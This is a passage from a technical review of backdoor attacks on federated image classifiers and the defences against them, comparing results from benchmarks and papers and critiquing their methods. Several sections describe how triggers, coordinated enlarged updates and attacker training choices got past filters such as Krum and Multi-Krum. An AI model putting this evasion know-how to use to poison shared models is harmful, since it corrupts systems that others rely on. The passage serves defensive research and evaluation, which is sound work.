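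A further step sets unusually large or small weights in the pruned layer to zero, on the theory that a backdoor needs extreme weights to override the correct label. Pruning and this step together cut average attack success from 99.7% to 8.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.4%. When the clients also fine-tuned the model between the two steps, accuracy was 96.9% and attack success 4.7%. Zeroing has to come last because the compromised client also takes part in the fine-tuning and strengthens the backdoor again. The theory about extreme weights may not hold for learned perturbations, which already push an image towards the target label and so depend less on the weights.

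### Training against reconstructed triggers

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence in which each honest client searches the shared model for small patterns that change its predictions, much as Neural Cleanse does. The client stamps these patterns on its own images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on them along with the originals. This counteracts the compromised clients' training once the server combines the updates. In use, the system also rejects any image that the model classifies with confidence below a threshold, such as 40% on CIFAR-10. The server needs no data, but the defence relies on honest clients to do the extra work.

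The tests used a patch trigger, with four compromised clients among the ten in every round. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy:

| Dataset | No defence | Krum | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100%, 98.7% | 0.1%, 97.6% | 1.9%, 96.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100%, 80.4% | 20.0%, 73.2% | 17.7%, 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7%, 77.8% | 18.8%, 40.3% | 22.9%, 71.3% |

Krum did slightly better than FLIP on MNIST and almost as well on Fashion-MNIST, although Zhang and colleagues say that all existing defences fail against this attack. Krum's guarantee did not even apply, because it requires more than ten updates when four are malicious. FLIP had a clear advantage only on CIFAR-10, where Krum reduced the model's accuracy by almost half.

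FLIP works better when clients reconstruct the trigger more accurately. In an easier CIFAR-10 test, where each compromised client attacked only once, training on random patterns left attack success at about 81%, the same as with no defence. Training on FLIP's reconstructed patterns cut it to 7.8%, and training on the attacker's actual trigger cut it to 2.6%.

Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP only against patches and left reflections and feature-space triggers to future work, so their results do not settle *FTA*'s untested claim to evade FLIP. FLIP also worked on CIFAR-10 with a different method of searching for triggers. Clients could therefore try a method such as FeatureRE, which reconstructed enough of a warp to remove the backdoor in central training, but they would have to repeat the search as the shared model changes.

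### Frequency analysis of client models

*FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) treats the weights in each client's model as a signal. The server applies the discrete cosine transform, which Chironex uses on images, and keeps only the low frequencies. It then groups the models by the cosine distance between these frequencies and averages the models in the largest group. The defence requires no images, but the server must see each client's model and most clients must be honest.

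These frequencies describe how values vary across a matrix of weights, not across an image, so a trigger made of fine visual detail need not produce high frequencies in the weights. The filter keeps about an eighth of the frequency values. The transform in its standard form does not change the angles between models, so any advantage over comparing the weights directly must come from discarding the other seven-eighths.

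On CIFAR-10 with 30% of the clients compromised, FreqFed cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero for a patch trigger and from 93.8% to 0.4% for a distributed patch trigger. Clean accuracy was within 0.2 points of its level without an attack.

The test that came closest to an invisible distortion used audio. Fereidooni and colleagues adapted an attack on speaker verification that hides its trigger in the low frequencies of a recording. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 82% to 87% of the time when the attacker poisoned only the training data, and FreqFed reduced this to zero. The researchers suggest that a low-frequency trigger in the audio makes the low frequencies of the weights more distinctive. The result is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, because FreqFed also stopped ordinary patch triggers.

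FreqFed also reduced Neurotoxin's success to zero in a word-prediction task, but it did nothing to stop Neurotoxin's patch in later CIFAR-10 tests by the designers of EDBA. FreqFed's effectiveness evidently depends on the task or the settings.

### Planting a probe in the shared model

A backdoor fades when the attacker stops teaching it, but Li and Dai (2024), in *BackdoorIndicator*, found that it can last longer if the model then learns another backdoor with the same target label. They use this to detect malicious clients:

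1. Before each round, the server trains the shared model to give random labels to 800 images unrelated to the main task. For a CIFAR-10 model, these come from CIFAR-100.
2. The selected clients train the model as usual. Honest training tends to erase the random labels, while training a backdoor tends to preserve those that match its target.
3. For each label, the server checks how many of its images the returned model still classifies as taught. On CIFAR-10, it rejects the model if the share exceeds 95% for any label.

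Before the check, the server also restores some averages that the network uses to scale values between layers, because changes in them would otherwise hide the effect. The defence needs public images but no images from the main task.

The tests of BackdoorIndicator included a pixel pattern and random noise blended into the whole image. Unlike most invisible distortion triggers, the noise is the same in every image. The researchers used both triggers with four training methods and three starting points for the attack. Averaged over these 12 settings, BackdoorIndicator caught 85% of malicious updates with the pixel pattern and 70% with the noise. Attack success averaged 15% with the pixel pattern and 20% with the noise. The noise therefore had a modest advantage against this defence.

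It had no such advantage under Multi-Krum or FLAME, which caught at most 5.2% of the malicious updates in any of these settings with either trigger. Both defences failed mainly because the attacker trained with a low learning rate. In a separate test with the pixel pattern, FLAME caught none of the malicious updates at the lowest learning rate and all of them at the highest. A claim that an invisible trigger evades FLAME therefore requires a comparison with a patch trained at the same learning rate.

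BackdoorIndicator also rejects many honest clients. In its best result against the pixel pattern with ordinary backdoor training, it caught 99.2% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 15% of honest ones. With one malicious and nine honest updates per round, more than half of the rejected updates would come from honest clients. A likely cause, according to *Coward* (2025), which proposes an alternative probe, is that neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to arbitrary classes with high confidence. An honest client's model can therefore appear to remember the server's random labels.

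Li and Dai assume that triggered images always differ from genuine images of the target class. This assumption is reasonable for a stop sign with a sticker, but less so for a learned perturbation that produces nearly the same activations as the target class. Training on such images may preserve the server's labels no better than honest training. Li and Dai note that one backdoor may not help preserve another in every combination.

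### Filtering updates, then fine-tuning

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, classify attacks by the distance between the average honest and the average malicious update:

$$\delta = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{malicious}}] \big\rVert_2$$

They argue that filters such as Krum stop attacks with a large δ, while fine-tuning on clean images removes backdoors with a small δ. If a filter works above a δ of 5 and fine-tuning works below 3, an attack with a δ of 4 survives both. The solution is to combine a filter and a form of fine-tuning whose ranges overlap. In the main tests, the server had 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images for fine-tuning, fewer than the average client's 2,400. Many federated servers do not have such data.

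The attacker in these tests was unrealistically strong, with full knowledge of the defence and of every honest update. Up to eight of the 20 clients were malicious. Multi-Metrics, one of the filters, combines several measures of distance between updates.

| Filter | Malicious clients that defeated the filter alone | Attack success with fine-tuning added | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning added |
|---|---|---|---|
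| Krum | 1 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations "undefeated" even with eight malicious clients, but they appear to count an attack as successful only if its success rate exceeds 50%. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of triggered images still received the target label. Four malicious clients were enough to defeat the combination that used norm clipping as the filter.

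The tests used established attacks such as BadNets and distributed patches, but no warping, steganographic or learned triggers. In this framework, a yellow square and a warp are equally hard to stop if their updates have the same δ. Judging by the centralised results for fine-tuning, the approach is promising against warps, but less so against patterns like those of Hao and colleagues, which work largely without poisoning.

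The paper describes four other filters from 2025. MARS looks for neurons that could contribute strongly to a backdoor, while MASA makes each model unlearn the main task and looks for unusually high errors. BART-FL and AlignIns compare the directions of updates, and AlignIns also compares the signs of the updates' largest values. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on all four but did not run them, so their claim that these filters can be defeated is a prediction.

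### Guarantees that depend on the trigger

Certified defences such as CRFL guarantee certain predictions but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, only against backdoors of limited magnitude. This limit concerns the numerical size of the trigger, not whether people notice it. If the limit is on the Euclidean norm, a change to the whole image can use it up quickly:

| Trigger (colour values from 0 to 1) | Norm in a 32 × 32 image | Norm in a 224 × 224 image |
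|---|---|---|
| White 3 × 3 patch on mid-grey | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Learned noise that changes every value by 0.005 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| Residual with a typical change of 11 out of 255 | 2.4 | 16.7 |

Very faint learned noise is easier to certify against than the patch, especially in small images. A steganographic residual like that of Li, Li and colleagues is about as large as the patch in a small image and far larger in a big one. How much a warp changes an image depends on the image, so a guarantee might cover a warped photograph of a cloudy sky but not one of a fence. A guarantee that assumes a limit only on the number of compromised clients would not depend on the size of the trigger.

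FLIP's guarantee depends instead on how accurately clients reconstruct the trigger. Suppose the attacker adds a fixed pattern $d$ to every image and an honest client reconstructs it as $d + e$, where $e$ is the error. For one honest and one malicious client and a model with a single layer, Zhang and colleagues derive a limit α for which

$$\max_i |e_i| \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_{\text{with FLIP}} - L_{\text{without FLIP}} \ge 0$$

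where $L$ is the model's total loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label. In other words, if the reconstruction is accurate enough, the defence cannot make the model fit the backdoor better.

This is weaker than a guarantee that the attack fails. If the probability of the target label falls from 99% to 95%, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.05, but the model still assigns the target label to the image. The proof also assumes that the same $d$ works for every image. No such $d$ exists for a warp, a steganographic residual or generated noise that varies between images, so the guarantee does not cover them.

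### Which triggers the designers chose

| Defence | Designers | Extra data or trust needed | Triggers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated pruning | Wu and colleagues | Mostly honest rankings; validation images or accuracy reports | Pixel patterns, distributed patches |
| FLIP | Zhang and colleagues | Extra training by honest clients | Patches |
| FreqFed | Fereidooni and colleagues | Access to each client's model; an honest majority | Patches, distributed patches, unusual natural images, triggers hidden in the frequencies of the data |
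| BackdoorIndicator | Li and Dai | Public images; access to each client's model | Patches, blended noise, unusual natural images |
| Filter plus fine-tuning | Fenaux and colleagues | Clean images; access to each update | Patches, distributed patches |

Among these defences, only FreqFed was tested by its designers against a warping, steganographic or learned trigger. Federated pruning appeared before WaNet and LIRA, which explains why its tests lacked such triggers, but the other designers who left them out could have included at least a warping trigger.

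Designers have an incentive to choose triggers that their defence can stop, but this may not explain the gap, because several tested difficult attacks, such as Neurotoxin, that vary how the attacker trains the model instead of how the trigger looks. That choice makes sense for defences that examine only updates, although it leaves out learned perturbations, which may need smaller changes to the model. The gap matters more for FLIP, whose success depends directly on whether the trigger is a small fixed pattern, and for pruning, whose success depends directly on which neurons the trigger uses.

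Designers also choose the settings for comparing their defence with others. Li and Dai ran their main comparison at a learning rate where Multi-Krum and FLAME detected almost no malicious updates. At the highest rate they tested, with the same uneven client data, attack success was 9.3% under Multi-Krum, 13.0% under FLAME and 9.6% under their own defence, BackdoorIndicator.

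## A common benchmark and what its success rates measure

Attack and defence designers each choose their own clients, datasets and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. In the 2025 results, IBA's learned noise succeeded almost every time on CIFAR-10, even when a defence rejected most of the malicious updates. Much of that success probably comes from the trigger's ability to fool a model that hasn't been poisoned, rather than from a failure of the defences.

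### The test conditions

The CIFAR-10 experiments simulate 100 clients, ten of them compromised. The server selects ten clients at random in each round, so one malicious client takes part on average. Honest clients first train a ResNet-18 network for 2,000 rounds, to a clean accuracy of 74.01%. Each defence then runs for 300 rounds without an attacker so the model can adjust to it. The attack lasts another 300 rounds, during which malicious clients put the trigger on 20 of every 64 training images. FEMNIST, the other image dataset, has 3,550 clients, one per writer, and 30 clients take part in each round.

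Dao and colleagues average the attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. They also report the highest rate in any round and the backdoor's lifespan, meaning how long its success rate stays above 50% after the attacker leaves.

The main tables cover five attacks. One uses a fixed patch, another uses a distributed patch, and a third relabels unusual natural images. A3FL uses a small patch whose pixels the attacker optimises against the model. IBA is the only one with an invisible distortion trigger, so the benchmark provides no evidence about warping or steganographic triggers. It is also unclear how faint IBA's noise was, because the paper leaves the attack's detailed settings to its published code.

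### Eight ways of combining updates

The table gives attack success rates for the fixed patch, A3FL's optimised patch and IBA's noise.

| Rule | CIFAR-10: patch | CIFAR-10: A3FL | CIFAR-10: IBA | FEMNIST: patch | FEMNIST: A3FL | FEMNIST: IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 97.6% |
| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 26.4% | 53.7% | 99.8% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
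| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 100% | 85.6% | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.9% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 90.0% | 100% | 66.9% | 64.7% | 98.0% |

Krum almost eliminated the fixed-patch backdoor on both datasets but had no effect on IBA. Robust learning rate was the only rule that kept IBA's success rate well below 100%.

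A3FL's patch is the same size as the fixed patch and also confined to one spot, but it did far better on CIFAR-10, so fitting the trigger to the model helped a lot even with a visible patch. On FEMNIST, A3FL had little advantage over the fixed patch under most rules. Dao and colleagues suggest that small greyscale images leave less room to optimise a trigger, although IBA still succeeded there.

Some of the defences appear to help the attacker. The fixed patch succeeded 58.2% of the time with plain averaging but more than 80% of the time under RFA, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold. A likely reason is the server's learning rate, which sets how much of the combined update the server applies to the model. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the defences that have such a setting, which implies that the others apply the whole update. In a separate experiment, they found that a higher rate makes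 the model both learn and forget a backdoor faster. The results fit this pattern, since the patch backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack with plain averaging but only 20 with the trimmed mean and 30 with FoolsGold. Differences between aggregation rules may therefore partly reflect the server's learning rate.

The low success rates under robust learning rate are also hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the patch averaged 11.3% at the end of the attack, but it had reached 100% in at least one round, and so had every other attack. A model that has stopped working could produce such swings, because if it gives every image the same label, attack success is 100% when that label is the target and zero otherwise. The rule did damage the model on FEMNIST. When Dao and colleagues trained on that dataset from scratch without an attacker, clean accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 27.9% with robust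 learning rate and 10.2% with FoolsGold.

*When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of federated intrusion detection, found a similar problem. On one dataset, attack success was low even without a defence because the classifier was too weak to learn the backdoor well.

The benchmark also weakens a comparison that many attack papers rely on. Chironex, IBA and both fractal attacks all used the distributed patch as a visible-trigger baseline. When clients were selected at random, the distributed patch's success rate with plain averaging was only 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, far below that of an ordinary patch. The clients that hold the pieces seldom take part in the same round, so their updates do not reinforce one another. An invisible trigger may therefore have beaten the distributed patch only because the patch was a weak baseline.

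### Rejected updates, successful attacks

Dao and colleagues also tested six detectors, which reject suspicious updates before the server combines the rest. One of them, RFLBAT, compresses the updates to a few dimensions and looks for clusters. Another, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates deviate from the prediction. "Caught" is the share of malicious updates that the detector rejected.

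| Detector | CIFAR-10 patch: caught | CIFAR-10 patch: attack success | CIFAR-10 IBA: caught | CIFAR-10 IBA: attack success | FEMNIST patch: caught | FEMNIST IBA: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 84.2% | 11.1% | 100% | 69.4% | 1.3% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 68.2% | 1.2% | 100% | 93.7% | 31.4% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 39.0% | 35.2% | 100% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 12.2% | 81.8% | 100% | 26.3% | 0.2% |
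| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 81.6% | 99.3% | 100% | 42.7% | 36.5% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 51.9% | 20.0% | 100% | 21.4% | 21.1% |

In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, Multi-Krum, FLAME, RFLBAT and FLDetector each caught almost the same share of malicious updates whether the trigger was a patch or learned noise. Only DeepSight caught a smaller share of IBA's updates than of the patch's. These results contradict the paper's claim that detection fell to "near-random or ineffective levels" against IBA and A3FL.

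Multi-Krum missed 17% of malicious updates with the patch and 18.2% with IBA. About 300 malicious updates arrive over the attack's 300 rounds, so it missed roughly 51 and 55 of them. Yet the attack success rate was 12.2% with the patch and 100% with IBA. Four extra updates can hardly explain a difference of 88 percentage points.

BackdoorIndicator's 99.3% result is less impressive than it looks, because only 13.5% of the updates it rejected were malicious. In rounds with at least one malicious client, about 15% of updates are malicious on average, so a detector that rejected every update would catch all the malicious ones with a precision of about 15%. BackdoorIndicator was no more precise than that, and it flagged 99.1% of updates in rounds without any malicious client. Li and Dai, who designed it, had reported far fewer false alarms, so the benchmark's version or its settings probably did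 not suit these conditions.

A server that rejects nearly every update hardly lets the clients change the model, and only about two of IBA's malicious updates would have got through in the whole attack. IBA still reached a success rate of 100%, while A3FL got about 20 malicious updates past the same detector and reached only 17.2%.

The two missed updates could have had an unusually large effect if the server rejected the honest updates in the same rounds, so this is not quite a test on a clean model. But Dao and colleagues also found that IBA's trigger had a success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any malicious client had poisoned its model, so the trigger evidently did not need a backdoor to work on many images.

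The rate could rise from 60% to 100% even with few poisoned updates, because compromised clients keep receiving the latest model and can keep improving the generator. The server cannot reject this part of the attack. The published results do not show how much of the increase came from better noise and how much from poisoning, because they do not include a run in which the attacker trained the generator but the server discarded all of the attacker's updates.

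On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught only 0.2% of IBA's malicious updates, while removing the same number of updates at random would have caught more than 10%. The malicious updates must therefore have been closer to the centre than most honest ones, which supports the prediction that a learned perturbation can produce inconspicuous updates. But Multi-Krum also caught only 2.1% of the malicious updates in the attack that uses unusual natural images, which have no added trigger.

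### Backdoors and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes an honestly trained model give the wrong label. The attacker needs a copy of the model, or of a similar one, but does not need to influence its training. A backdoor exists only if someone trains the model to respond to a trigger. A trigger like IBA's can work in both ways, since the attacker fits the noise to the model and then trains the model to respond to that noise more strongly.

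A high attack success rate does not reveal which of the two is responsible. Suppose researchers test a patch and learned noise on images that do not belong to the target class. They measure each trigger on a model trained only by honest clients, on an attacked model without a defence, and on an attacked model with one:

| Trigger | Honest training | Attack, no defence | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
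| Patch | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Learned noise | 60% | 96% | 64% |

With the defence, the noise succeeds on 64% of images and the patch on only 10%, so the defence seems to fail against the noise. But the noise already worked on 60% of images without any poisoning. A fairer measure is the share of the *remaining* images that poisoning converts:

$$g = \frac{s_{\text{attacked}} - s_{\text{clean}}}{1 - s_{\text{clean}}}$$

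where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the trigger's success rate on the honestly trained model and $s_{\text{attacked}}$ its rate on the attacked one. For the noise, $g$ falls from 36/40 = 90% without the defence to 4/40 = 10% with it. For the patch, it falls from 90/99 = 91% to 9/99 = 9%. The defence removes nearly the same share of the backdoor in both cases.

The formula assumes that a trigger that fools the clean model on an image also fools the attacked one. It also assumes that the attacker can fit the noise to the clean model, because noise made for a different model would understate $s_{\text{clean}}$. Hao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 77.39% of images without poisoning and 88.83% with it, so poisoning made the attack succeed on only about half of the remaining images.

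Someone who can use faint noise to change how a model labels a traffic sign is still dangerous, whether or not the model contains a backdoor. But filtering updates cannot stop noise that works on an unpoisoned model. Dao and colleagues suggest that future aggregation rules should try to make the model more robust.

The results of *BackDFL* point in the same direction. This benchmark simulates 20 clients that exchange models directly with ten neighbours each instead of through a server. Three of them are compromised. It reports the highest attack success rate among the honest clients, so its figures are not comparable with BackFed's averages. These are the results for Multi-Krum, first when all clients had similar data and then when their data was uneven:

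| Attack | CIFAR-10: similar data | CIFAR-10: uneven data | Traffic signs: similar data | Traffic signs: uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 12.8% | 20.5% | 6.0% | 77.3% |
| A3FL | 37.0% | 77.6% | 4.9% | 85.1% |
| IBA | 77.5% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 84.1% |

Neurotoxin does not optimise its trigger. On traffic signs, all three attacks failed when clients had similar data and succeeded when the data was uneven, so the outcome depended on whether the filter could detect the malicious updates. IBA's noise cannot have fooled an unpoisoned traffic-sign model, because Multi-Krum kept IBA's success rate at 4.6%.

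On CIFAR-10, the unevenness of the data made almost no difference to IBA, and none of the 13 defences brought its success rate below 67.7%. *BackDFL* attributes this to the dataset, because the model separates CIFAR-10's classes by small margins that optimised noise can exploit under any aggregation rule. That explanation fits an adversarial perturbation better than a backdoor that evades filters, so IBA's success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that its updates evade detection. Its failures on traffic signs are good evidence that a filter can stop it when honest clients resemble one another.

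### Errors in published code

Dao and colleagues also examined the code released with earlier attack papers. Most of it adds the trigger after preprocessing, the step that rescales colour values before they enter the network. In real use, the attacker can change only the image itself, before preprocessing.

Suppose preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from every colour value and divides the result by 0.25. Noise of 0.05 added after this step corresponds to only 0.0125 in the original image, so the trigger is fainter than its stated strength suggests. The error can also help the attacker. A value of 3 after preprocessing corresponds to 1.25 in the original, which is brighter than white and can't be stored in an ordinary image file.

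A3FL's code limits triggered images to values between −2 and 2. Dao and colleagues call this range impossible because the values should lie between 0 and 1. They report that the attack became significantly less effective once they corrected the range, but they give no figure. With the preprocessing in the example above, black becomes −2 and white becomes 2, so A3FL's range would be exactly right for preprocessed images. The mistake may therefore also come from confusing images before and after preprocessing.

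3DFed, an attack that disguises its updates, came with a version of the DeepSight defence that miscalculated the distances between clusters, which severely reduced the defence's ability to detect malicious updates. An attack tested against this version can appear to evade DeepSight because of this error. Neurotoxin's code used the same dataset to train the backdoor and to test it, so its success rate may partly reflect images the model had memorised.

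Dao and colleagues presented a newer version of the benchmark in 2026, and conclude that such bugs inflated the reported performance of several attacks. Several popular methods also achieved only limited results under standard settings. They add that most of the attacks take so long to train that a server could block them by setting a deadline. IBA seems vulnerable to this because its clients keep training the noise generator until it reaches a set success rate.

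BackFed may contain errors. Dao and colleagues say that mistakes are more likely in attacks with complicated trigger generation, such as IBA and A3FL, and that the FLAME defence is sensitive to its settings.

### Why IBA scored 27% in one paper and 100% in another

IBA's own paper reported an attack success rate of 27.07% on CIFAR-10 under Krum, compared with 100% in the BackFed benchmark. The real difference is probably larger, because IBA appears to have counted images of the target class, and leaving these out would lower its rate to about 19%. BackFed seems to leave them out, since several of its CIFAR-10 rates are well below 10%.

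The two papers used equally uneven client data, with α = 0.5, but differed in other ways:

| Setting | IBA's own paper | BackFed |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 200 | 100 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 10 |
| Malicious participation | One client in every tenth round | Random, one client per round on average |
| Length of the experiment or attack | 500 rounds | 300 rounds |
| Malicious updates | At most about 50 | About 300 |
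| Noise generator | Retrained at intervals, with 20 to 50 recommended | Optimised and shared by malicious clients in each round |

BackFed's attacker sent at least six times as many malicious updates. Krum uses only one update per round, so each extra malicious update is another chance to take over the model for that round. A generator that malicious clients renew every round should also fit the current model better than one they retrain occasionally. Both differences favour the attack, but renewing the generator more often would raise its success rate even if Krum never selected a malicious update.

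The schedule of the attack can matter as much as the trigger. When all the malicious clients took part in a single round and enlarged their updates, the visible patch succeeded 75.8% of the time under Krum on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.1% when clients were selected at random. The enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum selects updates that are close to their nearest neighbours. Any report that a trigger evades Krum therefore needs to include how often the malicious clients took part and whether they acted together.

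Three of BackFed's four authors (Nguyen, Doan and Wong) also wrote the IBA paper, so BackFed is not an independent check on IBA. They know the attack well and have an interest in its success. But they also reported that IBA's trigger works before any poisoning, and criticised the attack's demands on time and coordination.

### Which images count as successes

Recent papers have tried to remove other distortions from the attack success rate. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which proposes a federated defence, leaves images of the target class out of the rate, as Lian and colleagues do. It also averages the rate over the last 100 rounds and reports how much it varies.

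The attack success rate also counts ordinary misclassifications. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) trains a model on entirely clean labels, shows it triggered images, and calls the resulting success rate the "clean-label floor". The floor was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer but 6.1% for dogs classified as cats, because even a clean model confuses some dogs with cats. An attack success rate of 7% would therefore suggest a weak backdoor for the trucks but almost none for the dogs.

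*Federated Art Chase* (2026) similarly reports how often a federated model predicts the target label without an attack. In a test where attackers relabelled circles as doughnuts, the model trained without the attack mistook circles for doughnuts in 3 of 500 images (0.6%).

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses a stricter rule and counts only images that the backdoored model classifies correctly before the trigger is added, which excludes a dog that the model already mistakes for a cat. But this rule does not separate backdoors from adversarial perturbations. If an honestly trained model classifies a ship correctly but mistakes it for a cat once learned noise is added, that still counts as a success. For such triggers, only testing on a model trained without poisoned updates gives the right baseline.

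Attack success rates also vary by chance between runs. *When Does Trust Help?* first ran its experiments with three random seeds and then with six. With six, the attack success rate against one defence rose from 36% to 48%, and an apparently significant difference on another dataset disappeared. BackFed's main tables give a single figure for each combination, with no measure of variation. Repeated runs are unlikely to close the gap between 5.1% and 100% under Krum, but they could easily reverse the order of A3FL and IBA under robust learning rate, where the rates were 64.5% and 60.8%.

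## Comparisons that isolate the trigger

Invisible triggers differ from patches in three ways that might help them evade a defence. They are fainter, they usually cover the whole image, and some of them match features the model already uses. IBA's noise differs from a patch in all three ways, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. A few studies come closer to varying one property at a time. They suggest that matching the model's features helps an attack most, spreading the trigger over the image helps a little, and faintness alone hurts the attack. None of these studies tests a warping or steganographic trigger.

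### Visible triggers that survive defences

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used visible but natural-looking triggers. They had an image-editing model put sunglasses on photographs of faces and a small blue cap above stop signs. The backdoor made the shared model classify people in sunglasses as black-haired, and stop signs with a cap as a different sign. The attacker controlled two of eight clients, and all eight took part in every round.

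Herath and colleagues compared ordinary backdoor training with their own attack, SABLE, which uses the same triggers. SABLE keeps the malicious update close to the shared model and trains the model to represent an image differently once it carries the trigger. One of the defences, FilterFL, tries to extract what each update would newly teach the model and to exclude anything that looks like a backdoor. The table gives attack success rates:

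| Defence | Faces, ordinary training | Faces, SABLE | Traffic signs, ordinary training | Traffic signs, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 81.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

Even with ordinary training, a visible trigger worked on more than half of the images under every defence. A trigger can therefore get past these defences without being invisible, at least when the attacker sends a quarter of the updates in each round. The change in training had the largest effect under Multi-Krum, where it raised attack success by 32 points on faces and 35 on traffic signs. On faces, it also cut clean accuracy from 89.9% to 79.5%. HNTroj's gain over plain poisoning with the same warp also came from how the attacker produced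 the updates.

Herath and colleagues did not test a corner patch, so their experiments cannot support their conclusion that tests with corner patches underestimate the threat from natural triggers. They also acknowledge that natural triggers alone do not reliably get past defences. For comparison, they trained a model with only the six honest clients. They report its clean accuracy but not how often it classifies people in sunglasses as black-haired, which would have shown how much of the attack's success came from the backdoor.

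### Splitting a trigger or adding attackers

The distributed patch comes from DBA, a 2020 attack. The DBA paper reported that four clients each teaching one piece of the patch did better than one client teaching all of it. But four clients also send more malicious updates than one.

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several clients and 15 papers that use DBA as a test case. None of the 19 compared a split trigger with a complete trigger taught by the same clients. Lian and colleagues therefore ran 875 experiments that included three main versions of the attack:

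- one client teaches the complete trigger;
- four clients teach the complete trigger;
- four clients each teach one piece.

Each set of runs used the same clients, data and sequence of selected clients. The trigger was four short bars near the top-left corner. In the main experiments, the server randomly selected ten of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds. Only honest clients then trained the model for another 100 rounds.

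Adding attackers raised the success rate in every repetition of every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. When the split and complete triggers were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. Lian and colleagues also reproduced DBA's original setting, in which each attacker sends one enlarged update. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger still had a success rate 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who had sent one update. Four attackers with the complete trigger were 22.8 points above that single attacker, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four attackers.

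Splitting did not help the attack past defences either. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where FLTrust is a defence that compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean images:

| Defence | Complete trigger: attack success | Split trigger: attack success | Complete trigger: malicious updates accepted | Split trigger: malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
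| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Norm clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |

Like the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, these results make the distributed patch a weak baseline for judging invisible triggers.

The experiments also show how tuning can distort a comparison. Lian and colleagues first chose the length of the attackers' local training to suit the complete trigger. On two small networks, this made the split trigger look up to 56.1 points worse. When they tuned both versions equally, the split trigger did slightly better. A similar gap could appear in an attack paper if the researchers tune their own trigger but not the patch they compare it with.

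### Faintness

Shokri Kalisa (2023), in *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, changed only how strong a trigger is. The main trigger was a wave pattern over the whole image, and its intensity is the largest number of brightness steps (out of 255) that it adds or subtracts. One client was malicious, among 1,000 or 3,000 depending on the dataset, and it took part on a fixed schedule. With no defence and the same intensity in training and testing, the attack success rates were approximately:

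| Dataset | Intensity 100 | Intensity 60 | Intensity 20 | Intensity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 100% | 90–95% | Below 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97% | 90% | 35% | 8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fainter triggers were harder to teach on three of the four datasets, as in the tests of learned noise in *FTA*.

Shokri Kalisa then used different intensities in training and testing. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained at intensity 100 stopped working when the test images had the trigger at 60. One trained at 10 and tested at 100 worked on every image. A simplified model explains both results. Suppose that only the final layer learns and that activations change in proportion to intensity. If training at intensity $s_{\text{train}}$ stops once the trigger pushes the image towards the target label by an amount $m$, then

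$$\text{push in testing} = m\,\frac{s_{\text{test}}}{s_{\text{train}}}$$

Training at a trigger strength of 100 and testing at 60 gives only 60% of the push the attack needs, while training at 10 and testing at 100 gives ten times what it needs. The earlier inequality for the change in weights also predicts that a fainter training trigger requires a larger change to the model.

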